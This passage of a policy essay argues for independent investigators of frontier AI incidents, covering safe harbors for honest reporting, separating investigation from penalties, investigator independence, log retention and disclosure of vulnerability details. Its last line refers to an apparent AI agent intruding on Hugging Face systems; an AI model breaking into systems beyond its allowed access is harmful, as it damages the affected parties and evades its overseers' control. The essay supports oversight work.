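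Developers may object that a candid account of a failure will be used against them in court. GovAI proposes testing safe harbors for companies that report early and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also supports legal protection for taking part in a reporting system, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. But a broad safe harbor could leave injured people without a remedy. A narrower one would stop a plaintiff from using the company's report as evidence but leave the original logs available, much as crash victims can still sue an airline using other evidence.

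Even a narrow safe harbor might not work if the investigator could also punish the company. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems are rarely used both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because people don't volunteer information that may lead to a fine. This is a good reason to give the two jobs to different bodies, though a company may still be cautious about what it reports if it expects the regulator to read the investigator's findings.

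Another objection is that an investigator could become a political tool. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, opposes a regulator under White House control and prefers independent standards and audits. Independent investigators are compatible with that argument, but how they are appointed matters. Even an established board can be vulnerable. In May 2025, President Trump removed the vice chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board. Independence from industry may be just as hard to secure, because few people understand these systems well and many of them have worked for developers.

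Investigators can use logs of what users do, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that these logs raise privacy concerns even when companies use pseudonyms or combine people's data. Developers could delete ordinary logs after a fairly short time but keep the relevant ones when a credible report arrives. Even a report that went unanswered would then preserve evidence, provided it arrived before the logs were deleted.

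Companies may also worry that a published investigation would teach others how to repeat an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body, calls for timely information to reach "the right sets of actors". It is reasonable to restrict the details of an unfixed vulnerability in this way, but the risk of a repeat attack is a poor reason to hide that staff saw warnings and let a test continue. Investigators could publish the causes straight away and release the technical details once the developers have fixed the problem.

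Someone must also decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate. If only a developer's own report could start an investigation, a developer could avoid one by saying nothing. Breached companies, vetted groups and successful petitioners should be able to request an investigation, and the investigator should publish its reasons if it refuses. Most requests would probably fail, since a thorough investigation takes months and qualified staff are scarce. But Hugging Face could have made a strong request as soon as it found the intruder, without waiting to learn whose agent it was.
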